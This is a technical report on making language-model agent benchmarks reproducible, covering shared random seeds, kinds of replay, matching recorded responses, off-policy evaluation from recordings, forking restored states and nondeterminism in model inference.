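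Sharing random numbers between runs helps most when the runs differ by a small change over a short period. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, estimated how much burning a single firefighting agent prevented in one step of a simulated fire by replaying the step with and without that agent's work, in 256 cases. The variance of the estimates was 934 times higher when the two replays used independent random numbers than when they shared them. With independent numbers, 47% of the estimates were negative, which would mean that firefighting had made the fire worse, an impossible result in this simulator. But when Moghaddasi followed the effects of an agent's actions to the end of the fire, even 256 replays of each action with shared numbers were too few to rank the actions.

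Sharing seeds can also make a comparison noisier. Suppose the shop offers a second function, express refund, which also fails 20% of the time, and two agents each make one call, to different functions. If both functions fail when p is below 0.2, the agents always get the same result. But if express refund instead fails when p is above 0.8, the two calls never fail together. The covariance is then −0.04, and the variance of the difference is 0.40, compared with 0.32 on independent seeds. Both versions of the code implement the same MDP, so its transition probabilities don't determine whether sharing seeds will help.

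Ng and Jordan tested a milder form of this problem in a small grid world. They scrambled the random number differently for each combination of state and action. This left all the probabilities unchanged, but PEGASUS found slightly worse policies.

Sharing seeds also doesn't remove the agents' own randomness. Agent C, for example, retries after an error half the time. In 16% of scenarios a retry is both needed and successful, and in half of those only one of two copies of the agent retries, so the copies get different results in 8% of runs on the same seeds.

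### When the random numbers fall out of step

Common random numbers help only if both agents use each number for the same purpose. Agent D, like A, calls the refund function once and stops, but it looks up the order's status first. If the shop has a single generator, and the lookup takes a number from it to set the reply's delay, D's refund call gets a different number from A's. On the seed that gives 0.13 and 0.71, A's refund call gets 0.13 and fails. D's lookup uses 0.13, so its refund call gets 0.71 and succeeds.

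The lookup seems to have made the refund succeed, though it had no effect on the order. Both agents have a value of 0.80, but their refund calls now depend on different random numbers. The variance of the difference between their scores is therefore 0.32, the same as with independent seeds.

PEGASUS doesn't prevent this, because it uses one number per step and D's refund call comes a step later than A's. D's average over many seeds is still correct, but sharing seeds with A has no benefit.

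Epidemic simulations have the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine. It should change nothing, but if the program draws a random number to check whether the vaccine worked, everyone who comes later in the simulation gets different numbers. In the worst case, the results with and without the vaccine become negatively correlated, and sharing a seed increases the variance of the difference between them. Benchmark designers can test for this problem by adding a harmless call to a scripted run and checking whether any later event changes. If one does, the random numbers are out of step, but a run that stays the same doesn't prove that they are always aligned.

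Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a description of the event, instead of taking the next number from a sequence. In the shop, the description could consist of the function's name, the order number, and how many times the agent has called that function on that order. A hash function then turns the seed and the description into a number between 0 and 1. One seed might give:

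| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| refund, order 1, first attempt | 0.13 |
| refund, order 1, second attempt | 0.71 |
| lookup, order 1, first attempt | 0.46 |

A and D now both fail on this seed, and their results match on every other seed too. B fails on its first attempt and succeeds on its second, whether or not it looks up the order first.

The description must distinguish events that should be independent. If it left out the attempt, both of B's calls would get 0.13, a retry would never help, and B's value would fall to 0.80. The description must also leave out anything that depends on unrelated earlier actions. Counting all the agent's calls instead of just its refund calls would bring back the original problem, since D's refund would again be call number two.

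Choosing the description means deciding which events in two runs count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues stress that software can't make this decision automatically. If refund calls fail independently, it makes sense to count attempts. If they fail because the payment server is down for a few minutes, the random numbers should determine when the server is down, so that an agent that calls later can avoid the outage.

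*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique in a benchmark where a language-model agent chooses between two ways of limiting a crash in a simulated market. The simulator computes each random number from the seed, a category label, the time step, the market participant and the number of the draw. It runs both options on the same seeds, so the score can measure exactly how much worse the agent's choice was than the alternative in those runs. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, also labels players' random choices differently from the game's chance events, so an extra random choice by a player doesn't change the cards.

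*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned random numbers with the usual practice of giving two simulations the same seed but a single generator each. For a treatment that reached 10% of women at risk of severe bleeding after childbirth, aligned numbers gave the same precision with 38 times fewer simulations. At 90% coverage, the reduction was only threefold.

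The advantage also shrank over time. In a model of HIV prevention, alignment reduced the number of simulations needed by a factor of about 75 to 125 three years after the programmes diverged, but only by a factor of about 1.5 after 50 years, when the programme had affected almost everyone in the simulation. Agent benchmarks will probably also gain little on long tasks where two agents soon do very different things.

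Many protocols for comparing agents share seeds without ensuring that the same random numbers go to the same events. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which tests planning methods for language models, runs every method on the same list of seeds and attributes any differences in performance to the methods. That attribution is too strong unless the random numbers stay matched to events after the methods first act differently. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* resets its random number generators before every episode but claims only that each method gets the same initial environment.

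*NetForge RL* may have the same weakness. It repeats a run exactly if all the agents act identically, but one random number generator drives all the random actions. A defender that causes one extra draw would probably change the random outcomes of later attacks, so two defenders tested on the same seed may soon face different attackers.

### One seed is one draw

A score on a single fixed seed is repeatable, but it can be far from the agent's expected score. In the refund shop, agent A fails every time on 20% of seeds. Agents A and B get the same score on 84% of seeds, so testing them on a single seed usually shows no difference between them.

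A benchmark with many tasks has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose it contains 100 refund tasks and takes all its random numbers from one seed. A's score then has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, and on about 6% of seeds A scores at most 72% or at least 88%. If the published seed is one of these, every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same misleading score.

Restarting the generator with the same seed before every task is worse, because all 100 refund calls then get the same first number and A scores either 0% or 100%. Including the task's name when computing the random numbers gives each task different numbers and keeps the benchmark repeatable.

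Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that results can depend on Python's hash seed, which most evaluators never set. This seed can change the order in which a program lists items. In one security benchmark, runs with the same seed were identical for all seven agents tested on a local server. A different seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the overall score moved by at most 5 points because many of the changes cancelled out. Fixing the seed would have made the results repeatable but hidden how much they depended on it.

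The solution is to publish a list of seeds and average over them. *NetForge RL* uses 20 fixed evaluation seeds, separate from its training seeds. With 20 seeds, the standard deviation of A's score in the refund shop would be about 9 points, so even a published list can give a repeatable score that is far from A's average over all possible seeds. *Belief-State Engine* planned to use 300 seeds per environment but reported its main results on 40. In the refund shop, 40 shared seeds would give the difference between A and B a standard error of about 6 points, small enough to detect their 16-point gap but not a 5-point one.

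## Replay: what is repeated and how faithfully

A benchmark that fixes its starting state and random numbers should let another laboratory repeat a recorded run. Researchers use "replay" for several methods of doing this. The methods differ in which parts of the benchmark run again and which come from the record.

### Three kinds of replay

Action replay runs the recorded actions again in a fresh copy of the environment. The agent takes no part, so any difference from the original comes from the environment, the harness or the grader. In the refund shop, agent B's record might contain a refund call that failed, a second call that succeeded, and a stop. Repeating these actions on the same seed should again produce an error, a refund and a pass. But action replay can't show how the agent would react to a change. If the first call succeeded during replay, the harness would still make the second.

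Some graders depend on action replay. The grader in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares the database at the end of a run with one produced by replaying a reference solution. This works only if the environment is deterministic. In the unseeded shop, a reference solution with a single refund call would fail in one replay out of five, and the grader would then compare the agent's work with the wrong database.

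Response replay runs the agent live but gives it recorded responses. It tests the agent, or the software around the model if the model's outputs are also recorded. On B's record, agent C would see the same error and then retry only half the time. An agent that looked up the order's status would make a call with no recorded response, so Khatchadourian requires an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Response replay also leaves the database unchanged, so the agent may receive a recorded confirmation of its refund while the order in the shop is still *paid*.

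In playback, the actions and responses come from the record. Nothing runs again, so playback can't test whether a result repeats, but it can show what the agent did and help expose scoring mistakes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found such mistakes in TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. TAU-bench runs its grader only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Some runs of an agent harness called the Generalist ended without either, and the leaderboard counted them as failures.

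Grading the recorded runs afterwards closed the Generalist's gap to a rival harness. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required reading the database, where a run passes if the database is unchanged. But in 23 of the initially ungraded runs, the agent had made a database change that the task required, so it had solved those tasks.

A replay function's name may not indicate what it runs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an agent recorder with five replay modes, only two of which execute the recorded command again. The "exact" mode executes nothing and reports whether a run meets two conditions for exact repetition: a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call.

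### Recording only what a computer can't recompute

Systems researchers have long used replay to debug ordinary programs. One well-known tool, rr, records Linux programs such as the Firefox browser. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains its principle, which is to draw a boundary around a computation, record every input that crosses it and every source of nondeterminism inside it, and run the rest again. If a program reads the date and adds 30 days, for example, the recorder needs to save only the date, because the addition always gives the same result.

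rr records at the boundary between the program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Whenever the program requests something from the kernel, such as the contents of a file, rr records the result. It runs the program's threads one at a time and records when it switches between them. To switch at the same points during replay, it counts certain completed branch instructions and checks the processor's registers. It also intercepts the instruction that reads the processor's time-stamp counter.

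As a result, the program's memory matches the original almost exactly at every step. For programs with little parallelism, recording and replay each took less than twice the normal running time. *OmniLink* (2026), a tool for finding errors in concurrent programs, uses rr to replay failures found by randomised tests. Replay worked for failures in every system in the study, except those caused by processor cores seeing one another's writes in different orders.

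But rr doesn't recreate anything outside the boundary. During replay, it copies the recorded results into the program's memory without opening any files or changing the disk. If the program deleted a file in the original run, it gets the same confirmation during replay, but no file is deleted. In this report's terms, this is response replay, and a grader that inspected the disk afterwards would find none of the program's work.

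For a language-model agent, the model's output is the most important input that a computer can't reliably recompute. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records this output and reruns the surrounding code. It also measures how often the model produces the same action when called again.

### Replay at the network boundary

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) applies the same principle at the network connection. Its tool, agrepl, starts the agent's program and routes its traffic through a proxy between the agent and the services it contacts. The proxy saves each request and response, including those of the language model if it runs on a remote server.

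To replay a run, agrepl reruns the original command with all outgoing connections blocked. It computes a key from each request the program makes and returns the recorded response with the same key. When comparing runs, it separates meaningful differences in HTTP headers from noise, such as values that a content delivery network adds. The agent's own code runs again during replay, so the description in agrepl's documentation of replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution" is true only of the services.

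Mudasiru reports a fidelity of 1.0 over 250 replays of five workloads, and a 98.3% reduction in median time per step. The perfect score largely follows from the design, because a program that sends the same requests gets the recorded responses. The result is evidence that interception and matching worked on these workloads. But five workloads, replayed an average of 50 times each, provide little information about how often the tool would fail on other agents.

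The figure also doesn't cover changes in the services. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves a replay theorem for agents whose actions pass through a controlled interpreter, and acknowledges the same limit. Its replay is consistent with the recorded context, but the outside world may have changed since.

A network recorder also misses whatever happens inside the machine. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) gives the examples of local document retrieval, tools that run in the agent's own process, and access to the agent's memory. If an agent puts today's date from the local clock into a request, the recorder captures the request but not the clock reading. When the run is replayed on another day, the request contains a different date and may not match any recorded request.

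### Matching a request to its response

The rule for matching requests determines which errors a replay can detect. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses the tool's name and a hash of its arguments as the key for each tool response. This key detects changed arguments, but identical requests can have different responses. Agent B makes the same refund call twice and gets an error, then a success. A cache that kept only one response per key would return the same response both times, so B would either never succeed or never see the error.

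*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this problem by counting the calls to each function. It returns the first recorded response to the first call, the second to the second call, and so on. The replay stops if the agent calls a function more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change in sequence that leaves the counts the same. If an agent looked up order 1 and then order 2 in the original run, but reverses them in the replay, each lookup gets the other order's data.

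*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a replay tool for multi-agent systems that applies the strictest of these rules. A request must match the recorded one in both content and position, and any mismatch ends the replay. SymTrace's guarantee still holds only if the software between the recorded calls is deterministic and the experimenter resets, isolates or restores any relevant outside state.

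Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and then let it continue live, so the rest could still go differently. The same failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task. It recurred in all three attempts for 52.43% of the failures, compared with 41.42% for full reruns.

Replaying too much of a run can make a test useless. In one of Chronicle's six test cases, a faulty tool sells 1,000 shares when the customer asked for about $1,000 worth. If the replay returns the tool's recorded result, a developer who repairs the tool still sees the same sale. Chawla and Koul therefore run the tool live on the recorded request. To test this approach, they made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests with live tools detected 51, including every one that let the unsafe action through again, while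 tests that took every response from the record detected none.

Full replay in Chronicle was identical across 20 repetitions, but Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this follows partly from the test setup, in which the agents used a deterministic stand-in for the language model.

### 71 failed runs from AppWorld

Action replay is harder to get right because the environment has to produce its responses again. Liu and Lu tested it on an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran the agent's recorded code from all 71 failed runs unchanged, with no model involved.

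They reconstructed each run in two ways. The first used the declared settings, including the random seed 123. The second also reset the random number generator to 123 before running each piece of code the agent had submitted. They replayed each run twice per method, each time in a fresh process without network access, for a total of 284 replays.

Liu and Lu compared the printed output, the recorded changes to AppWorld's 12 databases, and the grader's verdict with its counts of passed and failed tests. They took the database changes from copies saved before grading. They counted a run as reproduced only if both replays matched.

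| What had to match | Runs reproduced, declared settings | Runs reproduced, generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict | 70 | 70 |

One run never reached the end, even with a limit of ten minutes, so 70 was the highest possible count.

Most of the difference between 42 and 68 came from the expiry times of login tokens. AppWorld's login function chooses these times partly at random, and the agent's code often printed them. Under the declared settings, 25 runs failed the strictest check because of these times. Liu and Lu executed the rest of the recorded code anyway, and 24 of the 25 runs ended with the original database changes and verdict; the other was the run that never finished.

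With the generator reset, only two finished runs failed the strictest check. The wording of their Python error messages differed, but their database changes and verdicts matched.

The expiry times made no difference to the outcome because the recorded code couldn't react to them. A live agent might, for example, log in again if it saw that a token was about to expire, so a match in the database doesn't mean that an agent could safely continue from the replayed run.

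Resetting the generator helped only in runs with repeated logins. All 41 runs with at most one login passed the strictest check both under the declared settings and with resets. Of the 30 runs with more than one login, one passed under the declared settings and 27 passed with resets. Researchers who studied only the failures they could replay under the declared settings would therefore lose nearly all the runs with repeated logins, including all 20 that used several apps. Liu and Lu did not test whether this selection would change which debugging method looked best.

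The resets worked, which suggests that the original harness did something similar, but the archive doesn't show whether it did. Resetting isn't a safe general fix, because it makes every interaction start with the same random numbers.

### Differences in the database

The four remaining runs that failed under the declared settings had the right output and verdict but different database changes. Liu and Lu sorted the rows before comparing them, since a program can harmlessly write the same data in a different order. The simulated phone's database still differed, including its text messages and random password-reset codes. The verdict stayed the same because the grader checks only what the task requires, and all four runs had failed anyway.

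Another run, with 65 interactions and 20 logins, passed every check under both methods. The two reconstructions had the same output, database changes, verdict and database rows. Liu and Lu then made one additional, identical call in each, requesting a password reset code for the same email address. Both calls returned the same response but left different rows in the simulated Spotify and Gmail databases.

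The two calls produced different codes because the generators had been at different positions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this kind of omission in their snapshots. Setting both generators to the same seed just before the call removed the difference in both repetitions. The codes were equally valid, so the example shows that hidden state remained, but not that it would change an agent's success.

A second test on the same run had a more serious result. Under the declared settings, the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens. With resets, as in the original run, every login drew the same random numbers and produced the same token. Liu and Lu's program logged out with the latest token and then tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked under the declared settings because the first token was still valid. With resets, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the server refused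 the request.

The original checks could not detect this difference because the program had printed only its first token, and AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, not in the databases. Both reconstructions refused the request when Liu and Lu forced them to use a single token. With different tokens, both accepted it in the one pair of replays that finished.

### Graders that change what they read

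The number of runs that pass the strictest check also depends on when the database changes are exported. Liu and Lu exported them before grading. Exporting them afterward would have lowered the number from 68 to 58 with resets and from 42 to 35 under the declared settings.

In the ten runs lost with resets, grading left the agent's results intact in the original databases. AppWorld's grader ran in the same process as the replay and redirected some of the program's database connections to the starting data. The export function followed the new connections and so described the wrong databases.

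Liu and Lu fixed the export by retaining the original change records before the grader ran. All ten runs then matched the archive in both repetitions. A simpler precaution is to save a copy before grading or run the grader in a separate process. Liu and Lu found no evidence that the verdicts were wrong, but a run that continued in the same process after grading could have used the wrong data.

AppWorld's problems may not be typical. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests how well models call functions. They found no differences in the returned values, the visible state or the verdicts, and grading changed nothing they checked. This evidence is limited because they chose the runs to cover different tools, and about three quarters of the calls were file operations.

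They also deliberately omitted the current directory from a copy of BFCL's simulated file system. The copy passed the check of the visible state, but the next command created a file in the wrong place.

### How strict a comparison should be

A single fidelity score is therefore meaningless unless it comes with a description of what the researchers compared and when. Under the declared settings, the share of the 71 AppWorld runs that Liu and Lu reproduced is 59%, 93% or 99%, depending on what had to match. Matching output doesn't guarantee a matching database, or the reverse, so the checks become stricter only when each one is added to those before it:

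| What must match | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Verdict and test counts | Database contents, as in four AppWorld runs |
| Also the database changes | Text the agent sees, such as expiry times |
| Also every observation | Unprinted requests, such as those using 20 tokens instead of one |
| Also every request and its arguments | The position of the random number generator |
| Also the complete state at the end | The route by which the program reached it |
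| Also the program's memory at every step, as in rr | Anything outside the recorded program |

Researchers rank replay tools for ordinary programs in a similar order. In *Debug Determinism* (2011), Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues compared tools that reproduce every value a program reads and writes, only its output, or only its failure. They warned that the weaker guarantees can mislead a developer. If a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5, a tool that only has to reproduce the output may find a run that adds 1 and 4, which correctly prints 5.

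Agent benchmarks can have the same problem. An agent may fail a refund task because the payment service returned an error, then fail it again in the replay because its login expired. The verdicts match, but a developer who studied the replay would try to fix the wrong fault.

What to check in a replay depends on its purpose. An auditor confirming a published verdict can ignore an expiry time that no one uses, but a developer tracing an agent's mistake needs matching observations, and anyone continuing a run from the middle needs the complete state.

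Khatchadourian points out that researchers have to make this choice before the run, because it determines what the recorder must save. If the harness saves only the conversation, no one can later check whether the databases matched.

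## Why a recording of one agent cannot score another

Replaying a recorded run can confirm an old result without running the agent again, but it cannot score a new agent, even though that would save the time and money of a live run. The recording contains the environment's responses only to what the original agent did, and a different agent will soon do something that the recording doesn't cover.

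### What a recording leaves out

In the refund shop, if agent A's only call fails, the recording contains a refund call, an error and a stop. Agent B would call again after the error, but the recording has no response to a second call.

A second call would have succeeded on 80% of the seeds that produce this error and failed on the other 20%. A's recording is the same in both cases, so we can't determine B's result from it. A thousand recordings of A would show that about one first call in five fails, but they wouldn't show how often second calls fail, because A never retries.

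A's recordings can't show whether second calls fail as often as first calls. They do in this shop, but if the errors came from outages that lasted an hour, A's recordings could look exactly the same and B's immediate retry would always fail. An evaluator would need knowledge of the shop to assume that the failure rates are equal.

### How soon a new agent leaves the recorded path

These gaps matter only if the new agent reaches them, which depends on how closely it resembles the old one. If it picks the recorded action with probability 0.9 at each step, it follows a 50-step recording to the end with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. On average, it repeats about nine actions before first departing from the recording. Even with probability 0.99 at each step, it departs in 39% of runs.

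An agent that departs from the recording has not necessarily made a mistake. It may read one more file and then continue as before, but the file is now in its conversation and may change its later choices.

Imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, has a similar problem. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that one mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. For 50 steps and ε = 0.001, this bound is 2.5 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if the error rate stayed constant.

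### Scoring agents against recorded actions

Many benchmarks for agents that operate phones and websites still use recordings. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The harness shows the model each recorded screen in turn and compares its action with the recorded one. The next screen comes from the recording, whatever the model chooses.

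Scoring an agent against a recording measures its agreement with the demonstrator. It can count a different but valid action as wrong, and it hides the consequences of real mistakes, because the next step starts from the recorded screen whatever the agent did.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats the share of tasks on which an agent matches the whole recording as a lower bound on its true success rate. It cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when it ran live. *UItron* (2025) also reports consistently higher live results and attributes them to the agent's freedom to explore and recover from errors. Recordings can also distort rankings, because an agent that works like the demonstrator will probably score higher on them than an equally capable agent with different habits.

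*GUI-Libra* (2026) proves a bound that relates the two kinds of score:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

J is the live success rate, H the maximum number of steps, and M the average probability that the agent picks the recorded action. η is the average probability that the agent picks a different valid action. C measures how much more often the agent visits some state than the recordings do, and is at least 1.

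With 50 steps, C = 1 and M + η = 0.99, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 50%, but if M + η drops to 0.98, the guaranteed minimum is 0%. An evaluator also can't calculate η from the recordings, because they don't show which other actions would have been valid. The proof also applies only if the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings.

Recording several solutions helps somewhat. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, merges matching screens from different demonstrations into a graph, so an agent can switch between demonstrated routes. The graph still has no result for an action that no demonstrator took.

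### Switching models in the middle of a run

Some coding systems switch models during a run, for example to save money on easy steps. Evaluating such a switch from recordings requires assuming either that the rest of the run would have gone the same way or that the new model would do as well as it did in its own recorded run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested these assumptions on tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

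The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each completed three sets of 30 runs, with up to 50 steps per run. The harness then recreated each run at two points, 30% and 70% of the way through, by starting a fresh container, re-executing the recorded commands up to that point, and restoring the conversation. Either the other model or, as a control, the same model then continued the run live.

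In 707 of 708 continuations, every re-executed command returned the same exit code as before. This is a weak check, because an exit code mainly indicates whether a command succeeded, and commands can return the same code but leave different files. But the swaps and controls started from states rebuilt in the same way, so rebuilding errors alone are unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

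The table shows what share of the remaining recorded actions the continuing model repeated before first doing something different.

| Original model | Continuing model | From 30% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B (control) | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| 4B | 14B | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| 14B | 14B (control) | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| 14B | 4B | 8.0% | 39.4% |

After an early swap, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recording was still valid. The new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of early swaps from the small model to the large one, compared with 35% in the controls. For early swaps from large to small, the figures were 77% and 6%. The 14B model's runs provide the clearer comparison because the small model often departed from its own recording even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random choice.

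Five swaps changed whether the task was solved, and none of the 359 controls did. Three switches to the larger model turned failure into success, and two switches to the smaller one turned success into failure. The evidence that swapping changes results is still much weaker than the evidence that it changes actions, because the five cases came from only three tasks. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change a task's outcome, the changes in all three tasks would come from swaps about one time in eight.

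Gonuguntla also tried to predict each swap's result from the new model's own complete run on the same task. The predictions were right at least 96.6% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. They missed all three successes and predicted two that did not occur. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, because it would have missed only the three successes.

Both models were small and quantised (their weights were stored at reduced precision), and they solved only 0% to 3% of the tasks in the original runs. The study therefore can't show how often recordings would rank two capable agents wrongly. Stronger models might choose the same next step more often, but their actions would have to match very closely for a long recording to remain valid.

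### Reweighting the recorded runs

Reinforcement-learning researchers have long tried to estimate one policy's value from another policy's runs, a problem called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. Let μ be the recorded agent's policy, π the new agent's, and hₜ everything the agent has seen before step t. The weight of a run with T steps is

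ρ = [π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / μ(a_T | h_T)].

The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both agents. The estimate is the average, over all runs, of each run's reward multiplied by its weight.

In the unseeded refund shop, this method can estimate agent B's value from runs of agent C, which retries after an error half the time:

| C's run | Probability | Weight | Reward |
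|---|---|---|---|
| First call succeeds | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Error, then the retry succeeds | 0.08 | 2 | 1 |
| Error, then the retry fails | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| Error, then C gives up | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.80 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.96, which is B's value, although C succeeds only 88% of the time. The method works because C sometimes retries. It would estimate B's value as 0.80 from agent A's recordings, however many runs A made. The recorded agent must have some chance of taking every action the new agent might take.

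Long runs cause a second problem. Suppose the new agent has no randomness, and the recorded agent makes the same choice with probability 0.9 at each step. Over 50 steps, about one recorded run in 194 matches the new agent's choices throughout. A matching run gets a weight of 194 and all the others get zero, so a thousand recordings contain about five usable runs. With 100 steps, about one run in 38,000 is usable.

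One refinement weights each reward only by the choices made before it. This makes no difference if the only reward comes at the end, as in most agent benchmarks. Another weights individual states instead of whole runs, which can help if many runs pass through the same state. But if the state includes the whole conversation, two runs in the same state have taken all the same steps, so the weights don't change. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives two-step examples in which these refinements increase the variance.

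Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine weighting with a model that predicts rewards. For a run with one decision, their estimate is

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − R̂(s, a)),

where V̂(s) is the predicted value of the new policy, r the recorded reward and R̂(s, a) the predicted reward for the recorded action. If the predictions are good, the difference in brackets is small and a large weight does less harm. For longer runs, the method makes this correction at every step. With the right weights, it is correct on average even if the predictions are poor.

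Jiang and Li also proved that, if the state is the whole history, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than this one has with perfect predictions. In a random environment, that minimum still includes the squared weights, so it can be very large. In a deterministic benchmark with a fixed starting state, the minimum is zero, but reaching it requires predictions so accurate that the recordings are no longer needed.

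The weights are less reliable when actions are free text, because two shell commands that do the same thing count as different actions if they differ by one character. *OTROPE* (2026) points out that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between models accumulate. Companies that host models often don't reveal these probabilities.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling and the doubly robust method on four agent benchmarks, using models whose probabilities the researchers could compute. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. To get agents of different quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. The average rank correlation with live results was −0.61 for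 importance sampling and −0.15 for the doubly robust method, so both tended to rank worse agents higher.

Their own method, which trains a model to imitate the environment, reached an average of 0.82. The model's predictions are still guesses in states the recordings don't cover. Most of the comparisons were between five versions of one agent, some deliberately made worse, so ranking two good agents would probably be harder.

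Off-policy evaluation is most useful when trying the new policy would be dangerous or impossible, as in medicine. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models are usually in a different position, because generating text takes fewer resources than grading it. If a benchmark has a working environment, researchers can run the new agent in it.

### Continuing from a restored state

Recordings can still help set up a live run. The harness restores a recorded state, and the new agent continues from there. Unlike the recording, the live environment can respond to whatever the agent does.

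In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) require that any fixed sequence of actions have the same distribution of results from such a fork's restored state as from the original state. In a deterministic environment, the results must be identical. The AgentCE-Bench snapshots that restarted the random number stream would fail this test.

Li and colleagues use forks to train coding agents. They return to a decision, sample a different action, let the agent finish, and compare the two final results. They prove that, for a step fixed in advance, the average difference equals the difference in expected success between the recorded action and the alternatives. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a similar proof for environments the agent can only partly see. The snapshot preserves the hidden state, so no one has to infer it from the conversation.

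If a developer chooses where to fork a run after seeing its result, luck can look like improvement. On the seed that gives 0.13 and 0.71, agent C fails half the time by giving up after the first error. If the developer restarts only the failed runs from that error, C succeeds in half of them, even though C hasn't changed. Control runs with the same agent, like Gonuguntla's, would reveal this.

Forks can also take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues used 133 of their 321 GPU-hours on them, and trained only on tasks that had passed a consistency check over three reruns. Their model solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training over the same time. In a smaller test, the advantage disappeared when they quadrupled the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying.

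A fork can reveal effects that are hard to see in the recording. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed single documents from a search agent's results and reran everything that followed. One question was about the political party of a governor of Hawaii. A passage that gave the governor's name but not the party didn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Across 23,322 cases, a document's usefulness on its own had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its effect on the run. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and some of the measured effects may reflect the model's remaining randomness.

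Even a perfect fork measures only how well an agent continues from another agent's work. A weak agent may do well if a stronger one has already found the bug. To score the new agent on the whole task, the harness has to fork at the first step, which is the same as running the benchmark normally.

A recording is more useful if the agent stays the same and only a tool changes, because everything before the first call to that tool is still valid. Chronicle's tests rely on this and run the tool live on a recorded request. Chawla and Koul call this method cut-point replay, and they also run the next model call live. The tests failed with all six faulty tools and passed with all six repaired ones.

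These tests still cover only the requests in the recordings. They missed 141 of the small code changes that Chawla and Koul used to check them, and 110 of those would escape any test built from the same recordings. For example, a tool may block trades whose value is above a certain limit. If a developer changes the rule to also block trades at exactly that limit, a recorded order far above it gets the same response as before. Detecting the change requires an order at exactly the limit.

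## Randomness inside the model and the need for repeated runs

A new agent has to run live, and its results can vary even if the environment doesn't. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but often it doesn't.

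### Why answers change at temperature 0

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1000 and rounds 1004 to 1000, then adds another 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. In a language model the differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

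GPUs, the processors that run most language models, do many calculations in parallel, but the calculations that produce a model's output normally don't depend on which part of the GPU finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, reported that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The article showed that a common explanation for varying outputs, that GPUs add up parallel results in whatever order they arrive, is mostly wrong.

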